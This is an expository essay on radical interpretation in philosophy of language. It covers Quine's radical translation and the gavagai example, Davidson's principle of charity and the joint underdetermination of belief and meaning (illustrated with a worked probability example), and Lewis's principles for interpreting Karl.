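# Radical interpretation: working out what speakers believe and what their words mean at the same time

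## What the interpreter starts with and what she has to find

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a speaker believes and what his words mean without knowing either in advance. The interpreter has no dictionary and no bilingual to consult. She can hear what he says, watch what he does and see what is going on around him. On some accounts, she has to work out his desires from this evidence too.

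Three American philosophers gave the problem its present form. In 1960 W. V. O. Quine described a narrower task, radical translation, in which a linguist translates an unknown language from observed behaviour and circumstances alone. Donald Davidson, a former student of Quine's, developed this into radical interpretation in papers from 1973 onwards, and David Lewis published his own version in 1974. Quine conceded that nobody really works under such bare conditions, since a chain of people who each know a little of a neighbouring language can nearly always help. *Davidson's philosophy of language of the field linguist* quotes Davidson as nevertheless writing that "All understanding of the speech of another involves radical interpretation".

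The question also matters today because some proposed AI designs would learn what is true from text people have written. Such a system would start with a record of what people asserted and have to work out both what they meant and where they were right.

### Quine's translator

Quine's linguist arrives among people whose language no outsider has studied. She can't use resemblances between related words, as a translator from Frisian into English can, or equivalents that have developed over centuries of shared culture, as a translator from Hungarian can. When a rabbit runs past and a local man says "Gavagai", she writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a tentative translation of the whole utterance, because that is roughly what she would have said herself.

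Listening will not get her much further. Suppose the language has separate sentences for "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The man volunteers only one at a time, so she never hears two of them on the same occasion and cannot tell that he would have accepted "Animal" every time he said "Rabbit". She has to put sentences to him and see whether he agrees, which means she must recognise his yes and no. Gestures are a poor guide because they differ between peoples. In Quine's example, she notices that her questions tend to get one of two replies, "Evet" or "Yok". She then repeats the man's own remarks back to him. If he mostly replies "Evet", it probably means "yes". She can also try each word as an answer to his remarks and see which leaves him calmer. This gives her a working guess, which she may have to abandon if all her later work based on it runs into trouble.

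She can now ask "Gavagai?" in many situations, but she needs to know whether the situation prompts the man's answer. He may assent all day to a sentence meaning that someone is away tracking a giraffe, whatever is in front of him. She can test "Gavagai?" by asking it before and after he sees a rabbit, to find out whether his answer changes from no to yes.

Quine used this test to define a sentence's stimulus meaning. A visual stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eyes over a short period. A stimulation belongs to the *affirmative stimulus meaning* of a sentence, for a given speaker at a given time, if there is at least one other stimulation after which he would dissent from the sentence, but would assent to it if he then received the first. Exchanging "assent" and "dissent" gives the negative stimulus meaning, and the two together make up the sentence's stimulus meaning. Quine spoke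 of stimulations rather than rabbits because a good enough fake rabbit would also prompt assent, while a real one in bad light might not.

The linguist is looking for an English sentence with about the same stimulus meaning as "Gavagai", but she cannot expect an exact match. Quine imagines a local fly, unknown to her, that stays near rabbits. Seeing such a fly above a movement in the grass would be enough for the man to say yes, but not for her. Quine could think of no experiment that would show how much of that yes comes from the meaning of "Gavagai" and how much from what everybody there knows about flies.

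People need little background knowledge to agree or disagree with "Red", but if someone asks "Bachelor?" at the sight of a face, the answer depends almost entirely on what the hearer happens to know about the man. Quine called sentences like "Red", and more loosely "Rabbit", *observation sentences* because their stimulus meaning stays nearly the same from one member of the community to the next. The linguist can begin translating with these. She can also use assent and dissent to identify a few logical words. An expression works as "not" if adding it to a short sentence turns the speaker's yes into a no and his no into a yes. It works as "and" if he accepts a compound formed with it exactly when he accepts both parts.

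### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

By this stage "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" match as whole sentences, but that match does not show that the word "gavagai" applies to rabbits. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear, and so is a rabbit stage, a brief slice of the animal's history. A man whose word applied to undetached rabbit parts would say yes and no on exactly the same occasions as a man whose word applied to rabbits. Pointing does not help, because nobody can point to a rabbit without also pointing to part of one.

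The natural remedy is to ask. The linguist points to the ear, then to the foot, and says the equivalent of "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A yes seems to favour the whole animal, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But she can ask the question only if she has already translated some local expression as "is the same as". If that expression means "is part of the same rabbit as", a man talking about parts would also say yes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* reports that Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed more refined versions of the remedy. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that a translator can always protect the odd reading by changing her translations of other words, though the resulting dictionary would look complicated and unnatural.

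Quine never produced a complete rival dictionary. He said that doing so would mean translating a whole language all over again, and that thinking about the available data was enough to see that rivals must exist. His case is easy to follow for the single word "gavagai", but for an entire language it rests only on a general argument.

In practice the linguist writes "rabbit", assuming that the people she is studying are enough like her to have a short word for whole animals. Quine did not object to this. He called such word-by-word equations analytical hypotheses and thought that no one could translate without them, but he argued that they go beyond anything in the speakers' dispositions to say yes or no.

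### What Davidson changed

Davidson's interpreter collects evidence about which sentences a speaker holds true, and when. *Holding true* is the attitude of accepting a sentence as true. This evidence suits her purpose because she can know that someone holds a sentence true without knowing which truth he takes it to express, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. She can tell that a German speaker accepts "Schnee ist weiss" before she has any idea that it is about snow.

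She is also after a different result. A translation manual pairs sentences with sentences, and a person could own an accurate manual from Turkish into German while understanding neither language. Davidson wanted a theory that gives the *truth conditions* of every sentence the speaker could utter, that is, the circumstances in which the sentence would be true. One such condition reads:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

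The statement that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white looks trivial only because the reader knows English. The left side names a German sentence, and the right side states the condition under which it is true. The theory derives this condition from smaller pieces. One axiom assigns snow to "Schnee", another states that "ist weiss" applies to a thing if and only if the thing is white, and a rule covers their combination. Davidson insisted on this construction because people learn a finite number of words and can then understand a seemingly unlimited number of new sentences.

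The form comes from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to define truth for formal languages. Tarski assumed that he already knew which sentences translate which. Davidson could not assume that, since translation was part of what he hoped to explain, so he required only that the stated conditions be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* sets out an objection to this. Since snow is white and grass is green, it is also true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, and Davidson's requirement seems to make this statement as good as the one about snow.

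Davidson answered that the truth conditions a theory gives for different sentences are connected. A theory that assigns grass to "Schnee" will give the wrong condition for "Das ist Schnee" when somebody says it while pointing at a snowdrift. The conditions also have to hold as laws, covering cases that never arise. If grass had been green and snow some other colour, "Schnee ist weiss" would have been false. These requirements seem enough to rule out the grass theory. They do much less to rule out a theory that assigns undetached rabbit parts to a word for rabbits, because that theory, with suitable changes elsewhere, gets every whole sentence right.

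A further gap remains between the evidence and the result. The interpreter observes what the speaker *holds* true, and she wants to know when his sentences *are* true. To get from one to the other she has to assume that he is mostly right. The philosopher N. L. Wilson, who gave this assumption its usual name, illustrated it in 1959 with a man called Charles who makes five assertions containing the name "Caesar":

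- Caesar conquered Gaul.
- Caesar crossed the Rubicon.
- Caesar was murdered on the Ides of March.
- Caesar was addicted to the use of the ablative absolute (a construction in Latin grammar).
- Caesar was married to Boadicea.

Wilson's rule for deciding whom Charles means by "Caesar" is to choose the individual who makes the most of his assertions true. Julius Caesar makes the first four true, if one grants the remark about his grammar. Prasutagus, Boadicea's actual husband, makes only the last one true. Applying the rule therefore shows both that Charles uses "Caesar" to name Julius Caesar and that he has a false belief about Caesar's marriage.

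Quine applied the idea to logic. He thought that if a translation has people sincerely accepting something of the form "p and not p", the translation is more likely to be wrong than the speakers are. Davidson extended the idea to everything a speaker holds true. Under this general *principle of charity*, the interpreter should interpret speakers so that what they hold true is mostly true and mostly consistent. Wilson's case is much easier than Davidson's, because anyone listening to Charles already understands "conquered", "murdered" and "married" and has only one name to work out. The radical interpreter has to apply the principle to all the words at once.

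### Whether there is an answer to find

So far the question has been a practical one about how an interpreter could find out what a stranger means from the evidence she can get. Lewis instead supposed that all the physical facts about a person were already available, and asked how those facts determine what the person believes, desires and means. He used the story of an interpreter at work to ask which facts make an interpretation correct. The two questions could have different answers, because some detail of the speaker's brain might help determine what he means even though no fieldworker will ever observe it.

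In a 1983 remark that *Davidson's philosophy of language of the field linguist* also quotes, Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker means and believes. On that view, if even this interpreter could not choose between two readings, there would be nothing more for her to find out.

Evidence *underdetermines* an interpretation when a rival fits all the evidence equally well. One of the two may still be correct, but the interpreter cannot tell which. *Indeterminacy* is the stronger claim that no fact decides between the interpretations that fit. Quine made this claim about translation.

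Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that Quine had shown only that the evidence doesn't settle which translation is right. Scientific theories always go beyond their evidence too, and nobody concludes from this that there is no fact of the matter about tables and trees, so Chomsky saw no reason to treat translation differently. Quine replied that translation stays open even after everything else is settled. Suppose two linguists accept the same complete theory of nature, A. A second theory, B, differs from A in its theoretical parts but predicts all the same observations. Both linguists have matched the speaker's observation sentences with their own, but one translates the rest of what he says so that he believes A, and the other so that he believes B. They agree about every physical fact, including everything he is disposed to say, yet they disagree about what he means. Quine concluded that there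 was no further fact for either of them to be right about.

The reply depends on Quine's view that nothing in linguistic meaning goes beyond what overt behaviour in observable circumstances can reveal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Kirk argued in 1986 that the case of A and B yields indeterminacy only if the matching of observation sentences exhausts the facts about translation. Anyone who grants that, he argued, has already granted indeterminacy, with no need for the two theories. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock attacked the conclusion itself. If it holds for strangers, it also holds for speakers of our own language, and then there is no fact about what a person means by her own words, although she ordinarily seems to know this better than anyone else does. Quine's premise about behaviour looks like the weak point. Someone who thinks that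 other facts, such as facts about the brain, help to fix meaning can accept the rabbit example and conclude only that the translator's evidence can't settle which translation is right.

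## Why assertions alone do not separate belief from meaning

Whether we read "gavagai" as referring to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, the same whole sentences are true on the same occasions. Davidson was most concerned with a difficulty that does affect whole sentences, and that comes from the kind of evidence his interpreter has to use.

### The argument

Davidson set out the argument in *Radical Interpretation* (1973) and *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), and restated it in a few paragraphs of *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983). The argument begins with the interpreter's evidence, which is a record of which sentences a speaker holds true and what is happening around him at the time.

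A speaker holds a sentence true because of both what it means when he uses it and what he believes. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Quine's example, a man holds "Gavagai" true because, for him, the sentence is true when a rabbit appears, and because he believes one has appeared. If either were different, he might not accept the sentence.

The interpreter starts out knowing neither what the speaker believes nor what his words mean. If she knew what his sentences meant, she could infer his beliefs from the ones he accepts, since a man who accepts a sentence meaning that it is raining believes that it is raining. She could also work out the meanings if she knew which beliefs his sentences expressed. She may be able to guess some simple beliefs from his behavior, such as that it is raining. But Davidson thought she could learn more detailed beliefs, such as that the rain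 will stop before the harvest, only through his sentences.

An interpreter can therefore change her account of what a sentence means and still fit the evidence, as long as she also adjusts her account of what the speaker believes. Suppose a man says "Gavagai" when a hare runs past. Perhaps the word means "rabbit" and he mistook the hare for one, or perhaps it covers both animals and he made no mistake. The interpreter faces *joint underdetermination* when different pairings of beliefs and meanings fit all the evidence equally well. The hare may not be a real case, because she could show him the animal up close in good light and ask whether "Gavagai" still applies. A simpler example rules out this kind of test.

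### The rain example

A speaker says "glip" on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Assume he says it exactly when he holds it true, and that "glip" means either "it is raining" or "it is dry". An interpreter records the weather each day and whether the speaker says "glip".

If "glip" means that it is raining, the speaker is right about the weather 90% of the time. If it means that it is dry, he is wrong 90% of the time. He would then believe that it is dry on 90% of rainy days but only 10% of dry days.

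Call a day a match if he says "glip" in the rain or does not say it in dry weather. On both readings a match has probability 0.9 and a mismatch has probability 0.1. If each day is independent of the others, a particular record of *n* days with *k* matches has the same probability on either reading, given the weather:

0.9ᵏ × 0.1ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For ten days with nine matches, this comes to about 0.039 under either reading. The two figures are also equal for ten thousand days, so no record of this kind can favour one reading over the other.

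The interpreter may have some opinions before she starts. Suppose she considers the two meanings equally likely and, whichever is correct, thinks there is a 0.95 chance that the speaker is right about the weather 90% of the time and a 0.05 chance that he is right only 10% of the time. She has four combinations of meaning and reliability to consider.

| Meaning of "glip" | How often he is right | Starting probability | "Glip" on rainy days | "Glip" on dry days | Probability after a long record |
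|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | 90% | 0.475 | 90% | 10% | 0.95 |
| It is raining | 10% | 0.025 | 10% | 90% | almost 0 |
| It is dry | 90% | 0.475 | 10% | 90% | almost 0 |
| It is dry | 10% | 0.025 | 90% | 10% | 0.05 |

The first match raises the probability that "glip" means rain from 0.5 to 0.86. A second raises it to 0.939 and a third to 0.949. If matches outnumber mismatches by *m*, the probability is

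0.95 − 0.9 ÷ (9ᵐ + 1)

which gets ever closer to 0.95 without reaching it. The early days help a great deal, because they count against the two combinations in which he would say "glip" mostly in dry weather. The two combinations that survive started at odds of 19 to 1. They predict the same thing about every day, so the odds between them never change.

The 0.95 is the trust the interpreter had in him before he said anything. If she had thought the two accuracies equally likely, she would have stayed at 0.5 forever. If she had been certain that he was right 90% of the time, she would have become steadily more certain that "glip" means rain. The same holds if she allows for a whole range of accuracies. From a long record she learns that 90% of days are matches, and her conclusion then depends only on how much likelier she had thought an accuracy of 90% than one of 10%. Inferring what a person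 wants from what he does raises the same problem, with wants and mistakes in place of meanings and beliefs.

Hearing a few more words would not settle which reading is right. Suppose the man also says "blonk", mostly when the ground is wet, and accepts "if glip, then blonk". On the ordinary reading, he believes that if it is raining, the ground is wet. On the reversed reading, he believes that if it is not raining, the ground is dry, which is just as sensible. The interpreter can give every basic sentence the opposite meaning in this way while leaving the meanings of "if", "and" and "not" unchanged. The man's beliefs will then be as consistent as before, but he will be wrong about most of what he sees.

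Davidson's principle of charity has two parts, which he named in a passage quoted in *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic* (Eelink, 2014). Under the Principle of Coherence, the interpreter looks for logical consistency in the speaker's thought. Under the Principle of Correspondence, she takes him to be responding to the same features of the world that she would respond to. In the rain example, only the Principle of Correspondence counts against the reversed reading.

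The example also assumes that the man is sincere. Suppose "glip" means that it is dry, and he is right about the weather 90% of the time but says "glip" only when he believes it is not dry. The record would again look the same. Davidson dealt with this by assuming that the interpreter can detect which sentences a speaker holds true. He argued that a speaker who wants people to understand him cannot systematically deceive them about which sentences he holds true.

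### Which gaps more evidence can close

Sometimes the interpreter has too little data. After one match she gives "rain" a probability of 0.86, and two more matches raise it to almost 0.95. If it has not snowed since she arrived, she cannot tell whether "glip" covers snow as well as rain, but the first snowfall should give her a good idea.

More observation does not help the interpreter decide whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts. But that choice does not change any sentence's truth conditions, so she and an interpreter who chose differently would always agree about whether the speaker had said something true. According to Eelink, Davidson found this kind of freedom relatively uninteresting and compared it to the choice between scales for measuring the same thing.

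The difference between the two readings of "glip" matters more, because they give a whole sentence different truth conditions. One interpreter thinks the man was right this morning, the other thinks he was wrong, and neither can learn anything from watching him longer. Davidson would use charity to reject the reading that makes the man nearly always wrong. But he thought smaller disagreements of this kind would sometimes remain, where nothing shows whether a speaker has an unusual opinion about what a word applies to or uses the word in an unusual sense. He held that there is no fact about which interpretation is correct in those cases.

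The comparison with temperature scales seems weaker here, because converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit never makes a true report false, whereas changing the reading of "glip" does. Ludwig, a philosopher who has written a critical study of Davidson with Ernest Lepore, similarly argues that an interpreter who matches a sentence with one condition in the world rather than another sees that she is giving it a different meaning. To her, it looks as if one of the two theories is right and she lacks the evidence to say which.

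### Whether charity is the only way out

Davidson's solution was to hold one of the two unknowns fixed and work out the other. In *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Ellis traces this idea to Frank Ramsey's work on decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. In Davidson's 1973 example, which Eelink sets out, the interpreter finds that German speakers hold "Es regnet" true when and only when it is raining near them. Relying on charity, she concludes that the sentence *is* true when and only when it is raining near the speaker.

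In the rain example, charity amounts to near-certainty that the man is usually right, but near-certainty that he is usually wrong would work just as well. An interpreter convinced that he misjudges the weather nine days out of ten would become equally confident that "glip" means it is dry. She could also assume that he makes the mistakes she would make in his place. So the argument about the two unknowns shows that she needs some assumption about his errors, but not that she has to assume he is mostly right.

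An interpreter has a practical reason to prefer charity, the assumption that a speaker is mostly right. Suppose a place has ten kinds of weather, one each day, and a speaker has ten words, each naming a different kind. He says one word a day, always the same word for the same weather. If he is always right, the interpreter can work out what all ten words mean. If he is always wrong, she knows only that no word means the weather in which he says it, which leaves 1,334,961 ways of matching the words to the weather. Davidson made this point more generally, writing that too much error or contradiction in a speaker would leave "no common ground" for judging where he agrees with the interpreter and where he differs. However, the usefulness of charity is not evidence that a particular speaker is mostly right.

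Davidson's main reply was that interpreters have to be charitable, because a creature must be largely consistent and correct to have beliefs at all. In 1973 he wrote that if an interpreter cannot make sense of a creature as mostly consistent, and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards, then there is "no reason to count this creature as rational", or to think that it believes or says anything. He later supported this by arguing that, in the plainest cases, a belief is about whatever normally causes it. The man in the rain example is in a state of mind that rain usually produces and dry weather seldom does. On this account, he believes that it is raining, and the reversed reading is wrong to treat the same state as a belief that it is dry.

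If this is right, the interpreter should never have given any probability to the man being wrong 90% of the time. If she rules that out, one match raises the probability of "rain" to 0.9, two raise it to 0.988, and more matches can bring it as close to 1 as she likes. Davidson's account still allows the man to be wrong one day in ten.

### From a method to a fact about speakers

Ellis objects that Davidson has moved from how an interpreter finds out what people believe to what beliefs are. He imagines someone with an old-fashioned view of the mind, on which beliefs are objects that pass across an inner stage. This person could agree with everything Davidson said about interpretation. On this view, the interpreter can't see the inner objects, so she has to make assumptions about them before she can work out what anyone means. Ellis thinks this view of the mind is confused, but he argues that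 facts about interpretation do not refute it.

Ellis argues that Davidson needs the further premise that, for any being with thoughts, some possible interpreter with access to all its potential behaviour could find out what it believes. People often understand each other, but that does not establish this premise. Similarly, some chairs are comfortable, and a comfortable chair must feel good to sit in, but it does not follow that all chairs feel good to sit in.

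Some philosophers reject the premise. Colin McGinn describes a person who systematically refuses to let experience shape his beliefs. McGinn says such a person could exist even though nobody could interpret him. Ellis adds a person whose overriding aim is to deceive anyone who tries to identify his thoughts, and who would die rather than give them away. His thoughts would still cause his behaviour, but it is not clear that anyone could infer the thoughts from the behaviour. Ellis argues that dismissing such people as too irrational to count as thinkers assumes the premise in dispute.

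Davidson's wording became stronger over time. The 1973 remark is about what we have reason to think, and *Davidson: Radical Interpretation*, an exposition posted on The Philosophy Forum, reads it this way. If dolphins had beliefs too different from ours to translate, for example, we would have no grounds for calling them rational or for denying that they are. By 1990 Davidson was writing that "what we could not interpret is not thought", which implies that dolphins could not have such beliefs. Ellis looked for an argument to support this stronger claim. The best candidates were Davidson's arguments that only creatures in communication with others can think, but these depend on the same premise about interpretability. Ellis concludes that support for the premise would have to come from somewhere other than radical interpretation, not that the premise is false.

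Ludwig reaches a similar conclusion by asking what follows from the public nature of language. He and Lepore accept that any speaker can be interpreted by *some* speaker in *some* environment. Davidson needs the stronger claim that any speaker can be interpreted by *any* other speaker in *any* environment. If the stronger claim were true, the interpreter in the rain example could understand the man where he is. She can do that only by assuming that he is mostly right, so he would have to be mostly right about the weather there. The weaker claim allows him to be mostly wrong there, as long as someone could understand him somewhere.

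These objections seem to defeat the claim that the interpreter's method alone shows charity to be compulsory, but she can still trust the man on ordinary grounds. It would be strange for a person to be wrong nine days out of ten, because he would have to detect rain as well as someone who is right nine days out of ten and then believe the opposite each time. Ludwig suggests that interpretation may be possible if the interpreter assumes that speakers are like us in certain psychological respects. Her 0.95 would then be an estimate based on what people are generally like. She could not base that estimate only on speakers she had interpreted earlier, because she would have needed an assumption about their accuracy too. At some point she would have to reason from her own case. Davidson could not allow that, because he wanted to explain meaning and belief entirely from the standpoint of someone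 observing another person.

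## The steps of an interpretation according to Davidson and Lewis

An interpreter who assumes that speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right still has to turn her record of the sentences they accept into a theory of their whole language. In Davidson's 1973 paper, she first looks for the logical words, then for sentences that people accept or reject as their surroundings change, and leaves everything else until last.

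### Davidson's procedure

The interpreter begins with sentences that nearly everyone always accepts, and with inferences that people regularly make. Suppose people accept "glip ur na glip" in every kind of weather, and still accept it when she replaces "glip" with any other sentence. This suggests that "na" means "not" and "ur" means "or". She can check the guess by watching how people reason. A man who accepts "glip" should also accept "glip ur blonk", and if he accepts "glip ur blonk" but rejects "glip", he should accept "blonk". She could not identify "or" just by asking about the two parts, as Quine's linguist did with "and", because someone can accept that a key is in one of two drawers without having a view about which.

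Davidson wanted the interpreter to fit elementary logic onto the language as a whole, which also shows her which expressions work as names, predicates, or words like "every" and "some". She relies on the Principle of Coherence, since she can recognise the word for "or" from people's reasoning only if they mostly reason as logic requires. She does not yet need to know what any of the sentences are about.

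Next she turns to sentences that people accept on some occasions and reject on others. As with "Es regnet", she uses the Principle of Correspondence to infer when such a sentence is true from when people hold it true. The same sentence can be true when one person says it and false when another does, so her truth conditions must mention the speaker and the time. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "Das ist weiss" is true when a person says it at a given time if and only if the thing he is indicating at that time is white.

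Each sentence she matches this way limits what its words can mean, just as "Das ist Schnee" ruled out grass for "Schnee". Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, shows how much work the interpreter saves by interpreting individual words instead of whole sentences. A language with ten names and ten verbs has a hundred simple sentences, and she could record a separate truth condition for each. If she interprets the words instead, she needs only twenty statements, plus one for each logical word. Every new name she learns gives her the truth conditions of ten more sentences.

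The interpreter turns last to sentences on which people disagree and sentences whose acceptance does not vary with the scene, such as those about the distant past. She already knows many of the words in them. She can rely less on correspondence here, because a belief that depends on a long chain of causes and inferences is more likely to be wrong, even in a sensible person. If a man accepts a sentence that seems to mean that his brother is at home, and she has just passed the brother on the road, she need not change her theory, because the man may not have heard that his brother went out. She uses what she knows about his history and psychology to decide which errors to attribute to him, while still trying to interpret his beliefs as coherent.

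The interpreter tests the finished theory as a whole. *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics* (Gross, 2012) describes the theory as confirmed if it lets her attribute attitudes to the speaker that plausibly make him as rational and as often right as possible.

### What consistency excludes

Reading "glip" as "it is dry" left the man in the rain example with consistent beliefs because it did not change the meaning of his logical words. A more thorough reversal, which changes some of those words, makes his beliefs inconsistent. In this reversal, every simple sentence means the negation of what it ordinarily means, "and" means "or", "or" means "and", and "not" keeps its meaning. The results below use "glip" for rain and "blonk" for wet ground.

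| Sentence | Ordinary reading | Reading after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| glip | It is raining | It is not raining |
| not glip | It is not raining | It is raining |
| glip and blonk | It is raining and the ground is wet | It is not raining or the ground is not wet |
| glip or blonk | It is raining or the ground is wet | It is not raining and the ground is not wet |

In every row, the last column is the negation of the middle one. Denying that two statements are both true means saying that at least one is false, and denying that at least one is true means saying that both are false.

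The same holds for longer sentences. Suppose the swap has already turned S and T into their negations. "S and T" now means that S, as ordinarily read, is false or T is, which is the negation of what "S and T" ordinarily means. Similarly, "S or T" now means that both are false, and "not S" now denies a denial. Since speakers build every longer sentence from shorter ones by these three steps, each sentence of the language ends up meaning the negation of what it meant. (If the language has "every" and "some", the interpreter has to swap those too.)

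People accept "glip or not glip" whatever the weather. After the swap, it means that it is not raining and it is raining. The speakers would believe this contradiction, as well as one for every other simple truth of logic they accept. They would also reason badly. Someone who inferred "glip or blonk" from "glip" would be concluding, from the fact that it is not raining, that it is not raining and the ground is not wet. The interpreter can therefore reject the swap for incoherence alone, without checking the weather.

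She can keep the swap, however, by adding that the man asserts only what he disbelieves. "Glip or not glip" is now a contradiction, and he says it because he thinks it false. "Glip" now means that it is not raining, and he says it because he thinks that false too, so he believes that it is raining. The two reversals cancel, leaving him with exactly the beliefs he had on the ordinary reading. Since those beliefs are equally consistent and equally true on both readings, neither coherence nor correspondence gives her a reason to prefer one.

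If the interpreter had Davidson's evidence, she could tell which reading is right, because on the swapped reading the man does not hold true the sentences he utters. But she first has to recognise when he holds a sentence true. Quine's linguist decided that "Evet" means "yes" by repeating people's own remarks back to them. This test assumes that people accept what they volunteer, and a man who volunteers only what he rejects would answer "no" to his own remarks. Davidson argues that a speaker who wants to be understood cannot systematically deceive his listeners, but this does not quite cover the case, since listeners who knew the man's habit would not be deceived.

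### Lewis's Karl

Lewis (1974) gives an explicit principle for this purpose in *Radical Interpretation*, which shares its title with Davidson's paper. He calls the speaker Karl and supposes that we know everything about him as a physical system, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what every particle in his body is doing, his whole physical history, and how all these facts depend on one another.

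From this we have to work out Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them, the same beliefs and desires as he would express them, and the truth conditions of his sentences. The first two differ because we could learn that "ownsnay isyay itewhay" expresses something Karl believes without knowing that he believes that snow is white.

Lewis takes his constraints from the common-sense theory that people already use to understand one another. He thinks this theory defines what beliefs, desires and meanings are, so nothing could count as Karl's beliefs unless it more or less fit the theory. He lists six principles and allows that some may be redundant and that he may have left others out.

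- Charity: Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, by our lights, given the life he has led.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, raising it should have the highest expected utility, meaning that it does best on average when he weights the possible outcomes by how likely he thinks they are.
- Truthfulness: his beliefs and desires about speech should make him a party to a convention of speaking truthfully, under the truth conditions that we give his sentences.
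- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules should yield those truth conditions.
- Manifestation: the sentences he is disposed to utter should normally express what he strongly believes, unless he has some special reason for deception or secrecy.
- Triangle: if one of his sentences has the same truth conditions as one of ours, he should believe or desire what it expresses to the same degree in either language.

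Lewis's principle of Charity allows speakers more error than a rule that makes them mostly right. Under it, we should attribute to Karl the errors we would have made with his evidence and training. Lewis suggests that a single way of learning from evidence should lead roughly from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his, and that a single set of basic values should similarly lead to our desires and to his. Even this holds only approximately, because training can change both how people learn and what they value. For example, Karl may or may not have learned to avoid hasty generalisation, or to like raw eel. Lewis's principle is close to the rival to charity that Richard Grandy proposed in 1973.

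The principle of Truthfulness counts against the swapped reading. Lewis's example is "Ionlay!", which is Pig Latin for "lion". If it means that a lion is present, Karl should want to say it only when a lion is present, and should believe that one is present when he hears it. He should also believe that his partners in conversation have the same desire and respond in the same way, and that they expect the same of him. On the swapped reading, "Ionlay!" means that no lion is present, so Karl would have to want to say it only when there is no lion. In fact he wants to say it only when there is one, so Truthfulness favours the ordinary reading. If a whole community asserted only what they disbelieved, and still understood one another perfectly well, Lewis would conclude that we had given their sentences the wrong meanings.

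### Two orders of work

This use of Truthfulness depends on knowing what Karl believes and wants before asking what his words mean, which is the order Lewis preferred. Lewis starts from Karl's behaviour and the evidence Karl has had over his life, and uses Charity and Rationalization to find his attitudes. At this stage he treats Karl's speech only as more bodily movement to explain. He then chooses truth conditions that satisfy Truthfulness and Generativity, and finally uses the Triangle principle to work out how Karl would express his attitudes in his own words. Manifestation needs no separate step, because it should follow from the rest.

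Lewis extended Davidson's procedure to cover desires. In this version, we start with provisional beliefs based on Charity and use Manifestation to find which sentences Karl accepts. We then adjust his beliefs and meanings together, trading Charity off against the simplicity of the grammar. After that, we use Karl's other behaviour to fix his desires. If the revised attitudes give him a motive for deception that we had missed, we must decide again which sentences he accepts.

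Lewis objected that this order leaves out Truthfulness and uses Karl's behavior to constrain his desires but not his beliefs. He thought that solving for beliefs and meanings from accepted sentences might leave many answers open, even if the full problem had a fairly definite one. The rain example illustrates this. Suppose the man also covers his grain whenever it rains. If he wants the grain to stay dry, he presumably believes that it is raining, and Truthfulness then gives "glip" its ordinary meaning.

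Davidson's order has another weakness because it relies on correspondence so early. If villagers accept a sentence whenever it thunders, the interpreter will take the sentence to mean that it is thundering, although it may mean that a god is speaking. She may discover the mistake later if the same words turn up in sentences about what the god wants, but by then she will have used her first reading to interpret many other sentences.

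The first step in Lewis's order is difficult because beliefs and desires are both unknown. Covering the grain would also make sense for a man who believes that the sun is shining and wants to shade the grain. Lewis needs Charity to make one set of desires more likely than the other. Piper, in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, objects that if what people value depends on their individual desires, their values are mostly not shared. Lewis can explain some of this variety, since people with the same basic values will want different things if they believe different things. But the more basic values vary, the less we can infer from Charity about Karl's.

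Davidson's point that we can learn a man's detailed beliefs only through his sentences is another reason against starting with attitudes. If the man's words are only noises at this stage, we have to explain them by the effects he expects them to have on his listeners, so we have to interpret the listeners too.

Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, doubts that Lewis could keep to his preferred order of interpreting attitudes before language. In his 1984 reply to Hilary Putnam, Lewis discussed interpreting a language directly, by choosing the reading that brings the speaker's whole theory of the world closest to the truth, though he remarked that it would be better to start with attitudes. Stalnaker does not see how to restate that account for thought without supposing that people think in something like sentences, which Lewis did not want to assume.

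Lewis regarded the order of the steps as a side issue. His imaginary knower has all the physical facts and unlimited patience, so he can try every complete interpretation and see which ones satisfy the six principles. A human interpreter has to start somewhere, and would probably move back and forth between what people do and what they say.

### Lewis's later theory

In a postscript added in *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) admitted that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic" way. He compared Karl to a faulty calculator of a mass-produced model. In calculators of that model, being in a certain hardware state counts as having 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state normally does. The state does something else in the faulty calculator, but Lewis says that the calculator still has the number in its register when in that state. Similarly, Karl might believe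 himself a fool because he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in most people, even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that belief.

Elliott argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that this correction belongs to Lewis's considered theory, which is spread over about a dozen articles and many letters, and that critics have too often attacked the 1974 paper instead. Lewis wrote in 1994 that the paper had begun as a conversation with Davidson and that he had granted too much common ground. On Elliott's account, we start with what common sense says about the usual causes and effects of beliefs and desires. We then find the physical states that play those roles in human beings generally, and work out Karl's attitudes from the states he is in.

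Two kinds of principle replace the 1974 principles for assigning attitudes. Principles of fit match the content of a state to its causal role. If round things before the eyes typically cause a state, and that state has the usual effects on belief, it is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. When several assignments fit equally well, what Lewis called principles of humanity favour the attitudes that make sense for a person to have. For example, they count against assigning someone a basic craving for a saucer of mud, or contents that group things in very unnatural ways.

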